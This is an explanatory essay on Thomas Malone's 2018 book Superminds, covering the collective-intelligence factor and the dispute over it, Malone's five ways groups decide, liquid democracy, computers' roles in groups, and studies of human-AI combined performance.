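# Thomas Malone's Superminds (2018): people and computers thinking together

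## What does Superminds argue, and how was it received?

*Superminds: The Surprising Power of People and Computers Thinking Together* is a 2018 book by Thomas W. Malone, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Malone argues that groups, rather than lone individuals, do almost all the intelligent work of human life. He calls such a group a supermind. He thinks computers matter mainly as new members of these groups and as a way to connect the people in them.

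Malone earned a doctorate in psychology at Stanford and worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto before joining MIT in 1983. In 1987 he, Joanne Yates and Robert Benjamin published "Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies", which predicted that businesses would coordinate more of their activity through markets and less through hierarchies. The Economist, in *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts* (2018), called the paper seminal and saw evidence for its thesis everywhere. In *The Future of Work* (2004), Malone argued that cheap communication would decentralise decisions inside firms. He told strategy+business in a 2013 interview, *Thomas Malone on Building Smarter Teams*, that he had considered a sequel on how companies could put this into practice. A dinner with the investor Esther Dyson and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who was working on a novel about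 intelligence that combines people and computers, led him to take up that larger subject instead. He founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence in 2006.

Little, Brown published Malone's *Superminds* in May 2018. The book has seven parts. Malone first defines superminds and asks whether a group can take an intelligence test, then turns to what computers can add. The long third part has a chapter on each of his five ways for a group to make decisions: hierarchies, democracies, markets, communities and ecosystems. The next two parts cover how groups create, sense, remember and learn. The sixth applies the ideas to corporate planning, climate change and the risks of artificial intelligence, and the last is about a "global mind" and whether the internet could be conscious.

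### The definition and its breadth

Malone defines a supermind as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". For years he had defined collective intelligence in almost the same words. In an interview with Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), he explained that *Superminds* separates the two terms. The supermind is the group, and collective intelligence is the property that makes the group a supermind.

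Malone defines each part of the definition broadly. The individuals may be people or computers, but also bees, ants or bacteria. The observer decides what counts as the group. One observer may pick a work team and another the American public, and Malone told strategy+business that even a single person could count as a group if the observer treats the neurons in that person's brain as the individuals. "Acting together" requires some interdependence among the members, but not a shared purpose.

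The word "seem" needs the most explanation. Malone defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so an observer must decide what a group's goals are before judging whether it achieves them. He gives the example of someone who colours in the dots on a multiple-choice IQ test to make a pretty pattern. That person will score low but may have done exactly what they intended. The mismatch between the observer's goal and the actual one is greater with groups, because the observer may have in mind a goal that none of the members has. One could rate the pedestrians on a New York sidewalk by how evenly they spread out, though each only wants to get somewhere without a collision. Similarly, economists rate a market by how efficiently it allocates a society's resources, though most buyers and sellers are just looking after themselves.

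Malone then distinguishes specialized intelligence, the ability to achieve specific goals in specific situations, from general intelligence, the ability to achieve many different goals in many different situations. His usual example of specialized intelligence is Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play tic-tac-toe. The distinction also applies to groups. A labour market that matches workers to jobs is good at one thing, and we can infer little from that about what else it could do.

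An obvious objection is that almost any group qualifies as a supermind. *What are superminds?*, from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, lists companies, governments, labour markets, scientific communities, the editors of Wikipedia and the whole US economy, because all of them "at least sometimes" seem intelligent. The observer may also choose the goal, so a crowd leaving a stadium would count as one. If nearly every group is a supermind, the claim that superminds are behind nearly all human achievement is nearly true by definition.

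Malone partly answers this in *Collective Intelligence* (2012), a talk for the website Edge, where he said that groups can also work together in ways that seem pretty stupid, and that collective stupidity is just as possible as collective intelligence. The label therefore depends on performance, and a company may earn it in one decade and lose it in the next. The summary service getAbstract adds that a supermind's activities must have identifiable goals, though this excludes little if the observer can choose the goals.

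Malone's May 2018 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, contains a stricter test: all superminds, he writes, can do things that their members could not have done alone. A committee that merely ratifies the opinion of its most capable member would fail this test. The broad definition doesn't imply the stricter test, which gives the idea some substance because one can compare a group with its members and find that it falls short. The broad definition is probably best read as the name of a subject. Malone can use it to ask the same questions about a firm and a market, but not to predict which groups will do well. For that he needed a measurement.

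### An IQ test for groups

The measurement comes from an experiment that Malone ran with four colleagues. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. A technique called factor analysis condenses this pattern into a single score, general intelligence or *g*, which is what IQ tests mainly measure. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), the team asked whether groups have a similar score, which they called *c*.

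The two laboratory studies involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, reached a joint moral judgment, planned a shopping trip under constraints and typed out a text together. These five tasks covered every quadrant of a standard scheme that sorts group work by the coordination it needs. Each group then played checkers against a computer, as a separate test of whatever the five tasks had measured. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and replaced checkers with an architectural design problem.

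Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, the correlation between tasks averaged 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance in scores and the next for 18 percent. In the second study, the figures were 44 and 20 percent. In individual IQ tests, the first factor typically accounts for a similar share, 30 to 50 percent.

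The 43 percent should be read with care, however, because with only five tasks, the largest factor would account for at least a fifth of the variance even if the tasks had nothing in common. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.28, the first factor would account for 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12 units of variance out of 5, or 42 percent. The 43 percent therefore restates the modest average correlation. Woolley and colleagues also report a more conservative calculation that counts only the variance the tasks share, in which the factor explains 31 percent in the first study and 35 percent in the second.

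The better evidence is that *c* predicted how well groups performed. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers, while its members' average IQ (0.18) and highest IQ (0.13) were not significantly correlated with that result. On the design problem, *c* again predicted how well groups did and members' average IQ did not, although IQ did predict the performance of 63 people who worked on the problem alone.

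Members' intelligence was not irrelevant to *c* itself. Over both studies *c* correlated at 0.15 with the members' average IQ and at 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. Malone calls the link moderate, which is generous, since a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2 percent of the variance. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c* at all. Three other things did:

- The average social perceptiveness of the members correlated with *c* at 0.26. The measure was a test called "Reading the Mind in the Eyes", in which people look at photographs of eyes and say what emotion each person is feeling.
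- Unequal turn-taking went with lower *c* (−0.41). This comes from the subset of groups that wore badges to record who was speaking.
- The proportion of women correlated with *c* at 0.23, largely because the women in the sample scored higher on the eyes test.

When the researchers entered all three predictors into one regression, only social perceptiveness was statistically significant, and barely so. The 2010 results are weak evidence for the conclusion, which popular accounts tend to draw, that social skill matters more than intelligence. With fewer than 200 groups, each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.07, and the correlations for social perceptiveness (0.26) and the most intelligent member's score (0.19) differ by about that much.

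### The dispute over the factor

The main challenge came the year before the book. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from the published research and found weak support for a general factor. They first objected that the factor explains very little of the performance on many of the tasks. The correlations in the 2010 paper support this. Squaring each task's correlation with *c* gives the share of that task's variance associated with the factor. The 43 percent is the average of these shares for five tasks, which range from 74 percent for the visual puzzles and 64 for typing down to 18 for moral reasoning and 14 for brainstorming.

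Their second complaint was that two statistical artifacts may have inflated the correlations between tasks. Some groups seem not to have tried, and a group that makes no effort will score badly on every task, which creates a correlation even without a common ability. The data also come from individuals nested within groups, which may have had a similar effect. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé thinks that leadership, communication and decision-making skill each affect a team separately, and that managers took to the single factor because they are always looking for a "silver bullet".

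Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, a few weeks after *Superminds* came out. They argued that Credé and Howardson had misread the evidence on how strongly the collective intelligence factor relates to the tasks, and that the data do not support the idea that members' effort and ability had inflated the correlations. They agreed that the field needed better measures.

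Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, collected 19 samples and found that every replication attempt by Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt had failed in part or completely. For example, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found the factor in groups that communicated by text chat, and found that the eyes test predicted it even though the members could not see one another. Barlow and Dennis also studied text-chat groups but found no general factor. Bates and Gupta, with 312 people in three studies, did find a first factor of the usual size, but individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups, and neither social perceptiveness nor the proportion of women had a significant effect.

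The choice of tasks may explain some of this. In a comparison of 21 experiments, Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a general factor across well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to a correct answer, but none across ill-structured ones. That fits the 2010 data rather well, since the two tasks most weakly related to *c*, brainstorming and moral reasoning, have no single right answer. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, also point to problems with the eyes test, citing research which found that most people score near the maximum and that the test partly measures vocabulary.

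Rowe and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance outside the test battery across 857 groups (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), half the correlation found for checkers in 2010. In the same line of research, members' average IQ predicted almost nothing (0.06). But older meta-analyses of group performance in general had put the correlation for average IQ at 0.28, so it is far from clear that testing a group predicts its performance better than testing its members.

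The largest study, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports Malone. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, found strong support for a general factor, *c*, and showed that it predicts performance on tasks outside the test battery. This addresses the worry about small samples but not the one about independence, since Malone and Woolley co-wrote the study. It also shifted the emphasis to how a group collaborates, which predicts *c* best, followed by individual skill and then the group's composition. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and concluded that a hierarchical model with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fits them better than the alternatives. Riedl and Woolley are two of the general factor's main defenders, so this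 is a real move away from describing each group with a single number.

Some small groups probably do consistently better than others across a fair range of tasks, and how they work together probably has a lot to do with it. Comparing this to IQ is a stronger claim. The experiments also have limited bearing on the rest of the book. They mostly involved groups of two to six people who spent a few hours together, and none of the groups in the 2010 studies included a computer. Malone's chapters on markets and democracies need their own evidence.

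### Reception

Early praise for the book came largely from people who knew Malone. His web page for *Superminds* carries endorsements from Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, who sat on the advisory board of Malone's centre, and from Dyson and Vinge, who were at the dinner that led him to the subject. Patrick Winston and Joi Ito, who had both run laboratories at MIT, also endorsed it. Winston wrote that the book puts worries about artificial intelligence in perspective, and Ito called it "refreshingly realistic" about computers. The page also has endorsements from Anne-Marie Slaughter of the think tank New America and Vint Cerf of Google.

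Much of the press coverage was friendly exposition. The Economist ran an interview and an extract, with an admiring introduction, but no review. Wladawsky-Berger, whom MIT News identifies as a visiting lecturer at MIT, devoted a Wall Street Journal column to the book in June 2018 and found that it "nicely explains" collective intelligence. He described the group IQ findings at length but did not mention that Credé and Howardson had disputed them the year before. Kirkus Reviews' short, favourable notice, *Superminds* (2018), also leaves out the dispute and repeats that social perceptiveness counts for more than having smart people in the group. Stephen Downes, who writes on learning technology, placed the book in the tradition of collective intelligence and the wisdom of crowds, and thought the interesting twist was that the individuals could be computers as well as people.

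Outright criticism of the book is scarcer than criticism of the experiments behind it. The clearest is Simon Cocking's review of the 2019 paperback for Irish Tech News, *Superminds, how hyperconnectivity is changing the way we solve problems*. Cocking liked the idea and the writing but thought that Malone spends too much time on why superminds could be a good thing and offers too few cases where one has transformed anything. He thought the book's example of crowdsourcing ideas on climate change, a project of Malone's own centre, was still embryonic, and that the part on solving the world's problems left readers to work out the answer. He also asked whether the wisdom of the crowd had produced Brexit and Donald Trump's election, a more pointed version of the breadth objection, since Malone counts democracies among his superminds. Kirkus had meant it kindly when it described the book as "rich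 in speculation", but Cocking, who wanted results, made much the same observation as a complaint.

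## How do the five kinds of supermind make decisions?

Malone sorts superminds into five kinds by the rule a group uses to decide what to do. This account does not depend on the group IQ experiments. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design Primer* (2021), a workbook for people who design organisations, gives a short rule for each kind. Malone went through them again in a 2024 interview, Asian Management Insights' *Superminds at Work*, with examples of what computers change.

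### The five rules

In a hierarchy, the group delegates its decisions to individual members, as a firm does with its managers. Malone uses Google search to show what computers add. Algorithms make all the operational decisions about what to show for a query, while people manage, train and maintain the algorithms. This is still a hierarchy in his sense, because people have delegated the decisions and can take them back.

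A democracy decides by voting. Malone's example here is liquid democracy, a system of transferable votes that needs a longer explanation below.

A market's decision is the sum of all the agreements between individual buyers and sellers. For example, nobody decides how much bread a city eats in a week; the amount is the total of all the individual sales. Principus' *Thomas W. Malone*, a Slovenian business site's reading notes on the book, adds that traders are bound only by deals they accepted, whereas all voters have to live with the same president. Software has long traded alongside people in financial markets, and Malone says it can now run online retailing with very little human involvement.

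A community decides by informal consensus, which rests on shared norms and members' reputations. On Wikipedia, people and software bots edit the same articles, and an edit survives if the others leave it alone. Computers can also keep track of who deserves trust. The philosopher Gloria Origgi (2015), in *What Is Reputation?*, calls the internet a "reputational device" because it collects people's evaluations and so delivers information that others have already judged. According to Principus, Malone goes much further and imagines algorithms that calculate each person's reputation from what they contribute and use, relative to their abilities and needs. He calls the result a cyber-socialist economy and mentions China's social credit experiments. But whoever chose how the algorithm weighs different contributions would have a good deal of authority over a supposedly informal consensus.

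In an ecosystem, whoever has the most power gets what they want, and the fittest survive. Malone calls this the law of the jungle. Members of the other four kinds of supermind cooperate at least to some degree by accepting an order, a vote, a contract or a norm, but an ecosystem has no such framework. The other four kinds also compete with one another within ecosystems. Countries compete through trade, culture and war, and within a country, corporations, governments, voters and communities struggle for power. Computers can shift the balance of power among these groups, for instance by spreading innovations faster or by giving an army new weapons.

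### Liquid democracy

In a direct democracy everyone votes on everything, but few people have time to study every question. Electing representatives saves time at the price of handing one politician all the questions for years. Liquid democracy is a hybrid of the two, and Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, describes its aim as approximating direct democracy within the limits of people's time and attention. It works as follows:

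1. Every voter may vote directly on every issue.
2. A voter who doesn't want to can delegate the vote to someone they trust.
3. The delegate can vote, or can pass on their own vote together with the votes they hold. In the example in *Melting Democracy*, A delegates to B and B delegates to C, so C casts three votes.

Malone adds that the delegate could be a computer. Green-Armytage (2015), in *Direct voting and proxy voting*, traces the basic idea of delegating votes to the 1960s, when the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that each representative should have as many votes in the legislature as they had received from voters. The third step, which lets votes pass along a chain, is new.

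In slides for an MIT course, Malone (2010) warned that voting works badly when the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, when people vote independently on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, adding voters magnifies their tendency to be right or wrong. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

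Suppose that 100 of the 101 voters, each right 60 percent of the time, delegate to the last one, who is right 70 percent of the time. Although each has chosen someone better informed, the group's accuracy drops from 98 percent to 70 percent because only one opinion now counts. *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (2021) shows more generally that, even if people delegate only to better-informed voters, no delegation rule that considers only each voter's immediate neighbours can guarantee an improvement on direct voting. A rule that considers more of the network can, under mild assumptions. So liquid democracy may well need someone to monitor where votes accumulate, which simpler descriptions of it leave out.

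The practical record is mixed too. In *Liquid Democracy*, Hall (2025) examines uses in blockchain governance, shareholder voting and AI oversight, and finds low participation and concentrated votes, but also some signs of promise. Malone's slides from a 2018 talk feature Germany's Pirate Party, which is a fair example of a pioneer but offers little evidence of how the method would work for a whole country.

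### Benefits, costs and who gains

Malone compares the five kinds on the benefits of group decision-making, its costs, and how evenly members share the benefits. In Principus' notes, democracies rate high on both benefits and costs. Hierarchies have equally high benefits and medium costs, but their members share the benefits unevenly. Communities rate medium on all three criteria, and ecosystems rate low on all three. Markets rate medium on costs, slightly below medium on benefits, and high on evenness.

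The rating for evenness in markets is hard to accept, since people with more money get more out of a market. Perhaps it means only that both sides of a voluntary trade expect to gain. It may also be a mistake, since the same notes say that ecosystems require a framework for cooperation, which is the opposite of how Malone describes them. The notes also credit Malone with the view that ecosystems made up of human groups generally tend, in the long run, towards the greatest good for the greatest number. This is surprisingly optimistic, given the low ratings of ecosystems for both benefits and fairness.

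Malone told the podcast of MIT CSAIL Alliances, an industry programme at MIT's computer science laboratory, that hierarchies are so common partly because they need less communication. Problems go up and directions come down, along only a few links. A democracy has to inform everybody, collect everybody's opinion and count the votes. In an organisation of 1,000 people, a manager might spend half an hour on a question, whereas a properly informed vote would take 500 hours of people's time, not including the count. But the group brings far more knowledge and more perspectives.

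Malone infers from this that cheaper communication will most help the forms with the highest costs. If a vote costs ten units and a manager's decision costs four, halving both saves five units on the vote but only two on the manager's decision. According to Principus, Malone expects all the kinds to benefit, but democracies and markets probably the most.

I think the inference is only half right for democracies, because it doesn't separate the effort of running a vote from the effort of becoming informed. Computers have removed nearly all the work of distributing a question and counting the answers, but a voter still needs half an hour to read about it. Malone's 2010 slides list a lack of time for everyone to become informed among the conditions in which voting fails. Delegation is one way around this problem, but it has the drawbacks described above.

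Markets are rated no higher than hierarchies for cost, so the case for them needs an extra step, which goes back to Malone's 1987 forecast that business would shift from hierarchies towards markets. Buying from outsiders takes more communication than telling an employee what to do, because the buyer has to find suppliers, compare them and agree terms. Mahroum (2025), in *Will AI Kill the Firm*, extends the argument to AI agents. Firms exist partly to avoid constant bargaining, and they lose that part of their purpose if software can draw up reliable agreements and enforce them automatically.

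Cheaper communication can also strengthen the centre of a hierarchy. In *What AI Will Do to Corporate Hierarchies*, Malone (2019) expected that AI might make some hierarchies more centralised, while much non-routine work would move to "adhocracies", loose groups that form around a problem. Fortune (2026) reports a centralising plan from Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and the investor Roelof Botha. They argue that firms have followed the Roman army for 2,000 years in routing information through layers of middlemen, and that AI could take over this work. Such a company would have fewer managers, but its owners and executives would cede no authority to a vote or a market. Which form wins therefore also depends on which costs fall and who controls the technology.

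### Fake news as a worked example

Fake news is a good case for comparing the five rules because who decides what people see differs under each rule. Malone has used the example himself, and his web page for the book lists a June 2018 item in The Globe and Mail, "Fake news is a problem. Maybe 'superminds' can help".

In a market, readers choose what to click on and advertisers choose where to spend, so a false story that attracts clicks earns money. Malone told Asian Management Insights that social media companies often design their filtering algorithms to maximise advertising revenue rather than to serve users, which he described as an unfortunate interaction between online communities and the market for advertising. A market could also discourage false stories if advertisers withdrew or readers paid for reliable news. But much of the harm falls on people other than the reader, as when a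 voter enjoys a false story about a candidate and everyone has to live under the resulting government.

A government hierarchy could order platforms to remove false stories. Hierarchies can decide quickly and clearly, but officials would have to rule on disputed facts, including facts about their own government. They would also depend on subordinates and platforms to tell them when a ruling was mistaken.

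A community would rely on reputation. Readers could flag stories, and flags from people with a good record could count for more. According to the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Mark Zuckerberg proposed something similar after the 2016 US election, when he said Facebook would give "the community" more tools to signal what was false. This approach spreads the work over many people and needs no official ruling on what is true. It fails when the community itself is wrong, since members of a group devoted to a conspiracy theory gain standing by repeating it.

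Voting on whether each story is true would be slow and would favor popular errors, although voters could sensibly choose the politicians who write the rules. If the parties can't agree on any of these methods, the ecosystem decides, which means the platform or the state gets its way, depending on which has more power. I would guess that the best arrangement combines three of Malone's rules, with readers flagging stories, firms acting on the flags, and elected governments setting limits on both.

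### How well the categories hold up

Malone says that most situations involve several of the five kinds, and sometimes all of them. In the MIT podcast he described every real company as a hierarchy that also contains a kind of labour market and a set of communities. He said this explains why change is so hard to impose from the top, since managers want changes that the communities don't. Geoff Mulgan, who has also written a book on collective intelligence, makes the stronger claim in Evonomics that almost all lasting examples of social coordination combine hierarchy with other elements. He also argues that successful networks create temporary hierarchies in a crisis.

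The one-line rules also make the boundaries between the kinds look firmer than they are. Malone defines hierarchy by delegation, but representative government also delegates, and liquid democracy consists almost entirely of delegation. It is also not obvious that algorithms belong inside the existing kinds. In 2019 Malone gave a keynote on his five forms at a conference whose title listed "Market, Organization, Democracy, Algorithm, or Community" as alternatives. He treats an algorithm as a member to whom a group can delegate, which works for Google search but seems less natural when the algorithm sets the reputations of a whole community.

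These problems matter little if the categories are used as a checklist for generating ideas, as in the *Supermind Design Primer*. In one of its exercises, an internal market matches staff to projects, replacing a personnel department that assigns them. Anyone can consider this idea without first deciding what counts as a market.

They matter more for the ratings, which are Malone's judgments. "High" and "medium" have no unit, and a form's performance depends on the problem. In lecture slides on group decisions, Galesic (2017) reports that quick ways of deciding, such as following the best member, suit simple tasks, while slower ones, such as following the majority, suit complex tasks. The effect of the communication network depends on the way of deciding. She concludes that there is "no one best group structure". A single rating for all democracies or all hierarchies is therefore rather uninformative.

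### Farrell and Shalizi's case for democracy

Before *Superminds*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly compared how well markets, hierarchies and democracy solve complex social problems such as global warming. In *Cognitive Democracy* (2012), they firmly favored democracy. Introducing the essay, Farrell wrote that democracy will on average solve such problems "a lot better" than the other two.

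Farrell and Shalizi picture possible solutions as points on a rugged landscape, where height stands for quality. Someone who only ever walks uphill stops at the nearest peak, which may be a low one. People who think differently get stuck in different places, so by pooling their views they can find higher ground than a group of cleverer people who all think alike. This argument comes from mathematical models by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Farrell and Shalizi add that powerful people who like the present peak may block the way to a better one. A good institution should therefore bring different viewpoints into direct contact and give people roughly equal power.

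They accept Friedrich Hayek's point that prices condense a great deal of local knowledge. A tomato farmer needs to know what fertiliser costs but not how it is made. But prices mainly convey scarcity, and buyers and sellers learn little about each other's reasons. Markets also let people turn wealth into political influence. Hierarchies send orders down well but are poor at sending unwelcome information up, because subordinates hesitate to contradict their superiors. Malone rates the benefits of hierarchy highly and gives this weakness less weight.

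Farrell and Shalizi take their positive evidence mostly from research on small groups. People reason badly alone and much better in an argument with someone who disagrees, and groups with persistent dissenters produce more and better solutions. They also cite simulations by Lazer and Friedman in which sparsely connected problem-solvers did better in the long run than fully connected ones, who all copied the first decent solution. Farrell and Shalizi use this to defend political parties, which keep rival ideas alive in separate camps. The simulations also raise a problem for Malone's enthusiasm for hyperconnectivity, his word for using computers to connect people at new scales and in new ways, because more connections may make a group agree sooner on a worse answer.

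Whole countries are very different from small groups and simulations, and Farrell and Shalizi concede that real democracies fall well short of political equality. They also define democracy more broadly than Malone, who defines it as deciding by vote. The benefits they describe come from the debate before a vote, and a country could hold votes with very little debate. Several of the online experiments they admire, including Wikipedia, are communities in Malone's scheme. The two comparisons therefore conflict less than they seem to. Farrell and Shalizi make a decent case for open argument among equals on hard problems, but they barely consider the time and effort it takes. For a routine decision such as a rubbish-collection timetable, a slightly better answer would rarely justify thousands of hours of debate.

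## What roles does the book give computers, and do mixed groups do better?

Computers can join any of Malone's five kinds of supermind. He prefers the phrase "computers in the group" to the more familiar "humans in the loop". He told Guszcza and Schwartz that people who say "humans in the loop" usually mean that computers will do almost everything and that we had better keep some people around in case something goes wrong. He would rather start with the human groups that already do the work and add computers where they help.

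In an excerpt from *Superminds*, Malone draws on Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, who thought a mind could emerge from many simple agents, none very intelligent. IBM's Watson worked somewhat like this. For a *Jeopardy!* clue about the president under whom the US fully recognised Communist China, some of its agents proposed presidents, others searched encyclopedias, and their votes settled on Jimmy Carter. Malone suggests that people could be some of the agents. They would supply general intelligence and computers would supply knowledge and specialized skills, so nobody would have to wait for a computer with general intelligence.

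Computers can also connect people, and Malone thinks this hyperconnectivity matters even more. Email, the web and social media need little artificial intelligence, yet they account for most of what people do with computers. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that we overestimate AI because a machine as clever as a person is easy to imagine but hard to build. By contrast, we have already put billions of people online but struggle to imagine what they could do together. One possibility in Principus' notes on the book is "hyperspecialized" work, in which someone who can reach customers worldwide makes a living from one very narrow task.

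### Tools, assistants, peers and managers

Malone takes his four roles for computers from roles people already play in groups and orders them by how much the computer does on its own.

A tool does what its user tells it to and needs more or less constant attention. Malone's examples are spreadsheets and word processors.

An assistant takes more initiative and may know things that the user doesn't. Guszcza, a data scientist at the consultancy Deloitte, suggested insurance underwriting as an example, and Malone agreed. The software completes the simplest cases itself, may need a person to clarify some information in moderately complex ones, and leaves the complex ones to the underwriter. Another example, from Principus, is WatsonPaths, which IBM was developing with the Cleveland Clinic to help doctors diagnose patients.

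A computer acting as a peer does the same kind of job as the people around it. One of Malone's favourite examples is a set of programs that traded alongside people in prediction markets. In the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, the example is a self-driving car in the next lane.

A computer acts as a manager when it directs people or evaluates their work. Traffic lights do what police officers used to do at busy junctions, and people accept this as normal. Malone expects more software that works out which tasks a job requires, predicts who would do each one best and assigns it to that person. CrowdForge, a system that uses online workers to write documents such as encyclopedia articles, fits better here than among the peers, where Principus lists it. The software splits the article into small jobs, hands them out and assembles the results, while people do the writing.

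Malone's other example of a manager is Foldit, an online game about protein molecules. Players look for new ways to fold a protein in three dimensions, and the software calculates the energy of each attempt, which indicates how good the fold is. Malone said that people were better than computers at finding folds and computers much better at evaluating them, and he credited the combination with progress towards treatments for AIDS. People lost their advantage at working out how a natural protein folds in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could.

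Malone seems to rank the four roles by two things, a computer's initiative and its authority over people, and a machine can have either without the other. A traffic light has far less discretion than a trading program, yet Malone ranks it higher because people obey it. Foldit's software also has little discretion, since it only applies a formula that scientists chose.

### Five processes and a strategy machine

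The roles describe a computer's place in the group. For the work itself, Malone lists five processes that any intelligent system needs: it must create possible actions, decide among them, sense what is going on, remember what it knows and learn from experience. The book's main example of all five together is corporate planning, and Malone's 2018 slides match each process to a method:

- **Create:** "contest webs", or linked competitions for ideas. In the slides' climate example, basic proposals on matters such as energy supply feed into plans for countries, which feed into global plans. A company could open its planning to many more employees in a similar way.
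- **Decide:** prediction markets, which estimate how well a plan would work.
- **Sense:** large datasets. Principus mentions Amazon's models of how customers respond to prices and how supply costs depend on where the warehouses are.
- **Remember:** a stock of generic strategies, such as competing on cost or outsourcing more work, that software can suggest to planners.
- **Learn:** "cyber-human learning loops", in which people and computers record past cases, spot the patterns that recur and automate them.

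Malone calls the whole arrangement a cyber-human strategy machine. People would probably still make the final decisions, since nobody has a nearly complete computer model of even one company. The machine is a design for the future, and it's only worth building if mixed groups of people and computers do better. Malone had tested this for one part of the design, the prediction market.

### The football experiment

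In a prediction market, people trade shares in forecasts. In an example from Malone's slides, a share pays $1 if September sales fall between 1,500 and 1,600 units and nothing if they don't. If the share costs 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70 percent expects to make ten cents and will buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50 percent will sell. The price therefore ends up close to the traders' average estimate of the probability.

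In *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*, Nagar and Malone (2011) used prediction markets to test whether people and programs predict better together. Nagar's master's thesis, *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions* (2012), which Malone supervised, gives the details. In 20 sessions, groups of 15 to 19 people watched a video of an American football game that stopped just before each of 20 plays. At each stop, they had three and a half minutes to trade shares in "run" and "pass" before the video continued and showed what the team did.

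Ten simple neural networks joined the trading for half of the plays in each session. Their only inputs were which attempt the team was on, how many yards it needed and whether the previous play had been a pass. The people knew that programs would trade in some markets but generally couldn't tell which. In ten more sessions, the programs traded only with one another.

| Who traded | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Area under ROC curve |
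|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.197 | 0.415 | 0.76 |
| Programs | 0.172 | 0.349 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.90 |

The error is the gap between the closing price and what happened. If the price implied a 70 percent chance of a pass and the team passed, the error is 0.3. Squaring the errors gives big misses more weight. A forecaster who always said 50 percent would have a squared error of 0.25. The ROC figure is the chance that the price implied a higher probability of a pass before a randomly chosen pass than before a randomly chosen run.

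The mixed markets did best on squared error and on the ROC measure, but only tied with the programs on absolute error. In his slides, Malone says that the combination is more accurate than either alone, but doesn't mention the tie. Nagar and Malone, in a short paper also called *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*, explain that the programs were better on average but made more big errors. People could see the teams' formation and body language and hear the announcers. They probably prevented some of the programs' worst mistakes, which would lower squared error more than absolute error.

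Nagar and Malone call their experiment a proof of concept, which is about right. The 600 market results all concern the same 20 plays from one game. The mixed markets also had more traders than the other two kinds, which may explain some of their advantage.

### What 106 experiments found

Malone later helped test the idea on a much larger scale. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

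They compared each combination with two baselines. Human augmentation means that the combination beats the human alone, and the average effect was 0.64. Human–AI synergy means that it beats both the human alone and the AI alone, and the average effect was −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, AI helped people, but the better of the two alone outperformed the combination. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this "our most surprising finding".

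Results varied widely around the average. Synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The creation figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and is not significantly different from zero, but it is significantly higher than the decision figure. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the type of task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Explaining the AI's advice or showing its confidence made no significant difference, though researchers have studied both a great deal.

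Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both. On bird images, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the combination 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the combination 69 percent, so the AI helped people, but they would have done better by copying its answers. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

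A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95 percent of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88 percent of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). The bird-watchers came within five points of this limit, while the review-readers fell 19 points short. The person or the AI was usually right about a review, but people couldn't tell which to believe when the two disagreed.

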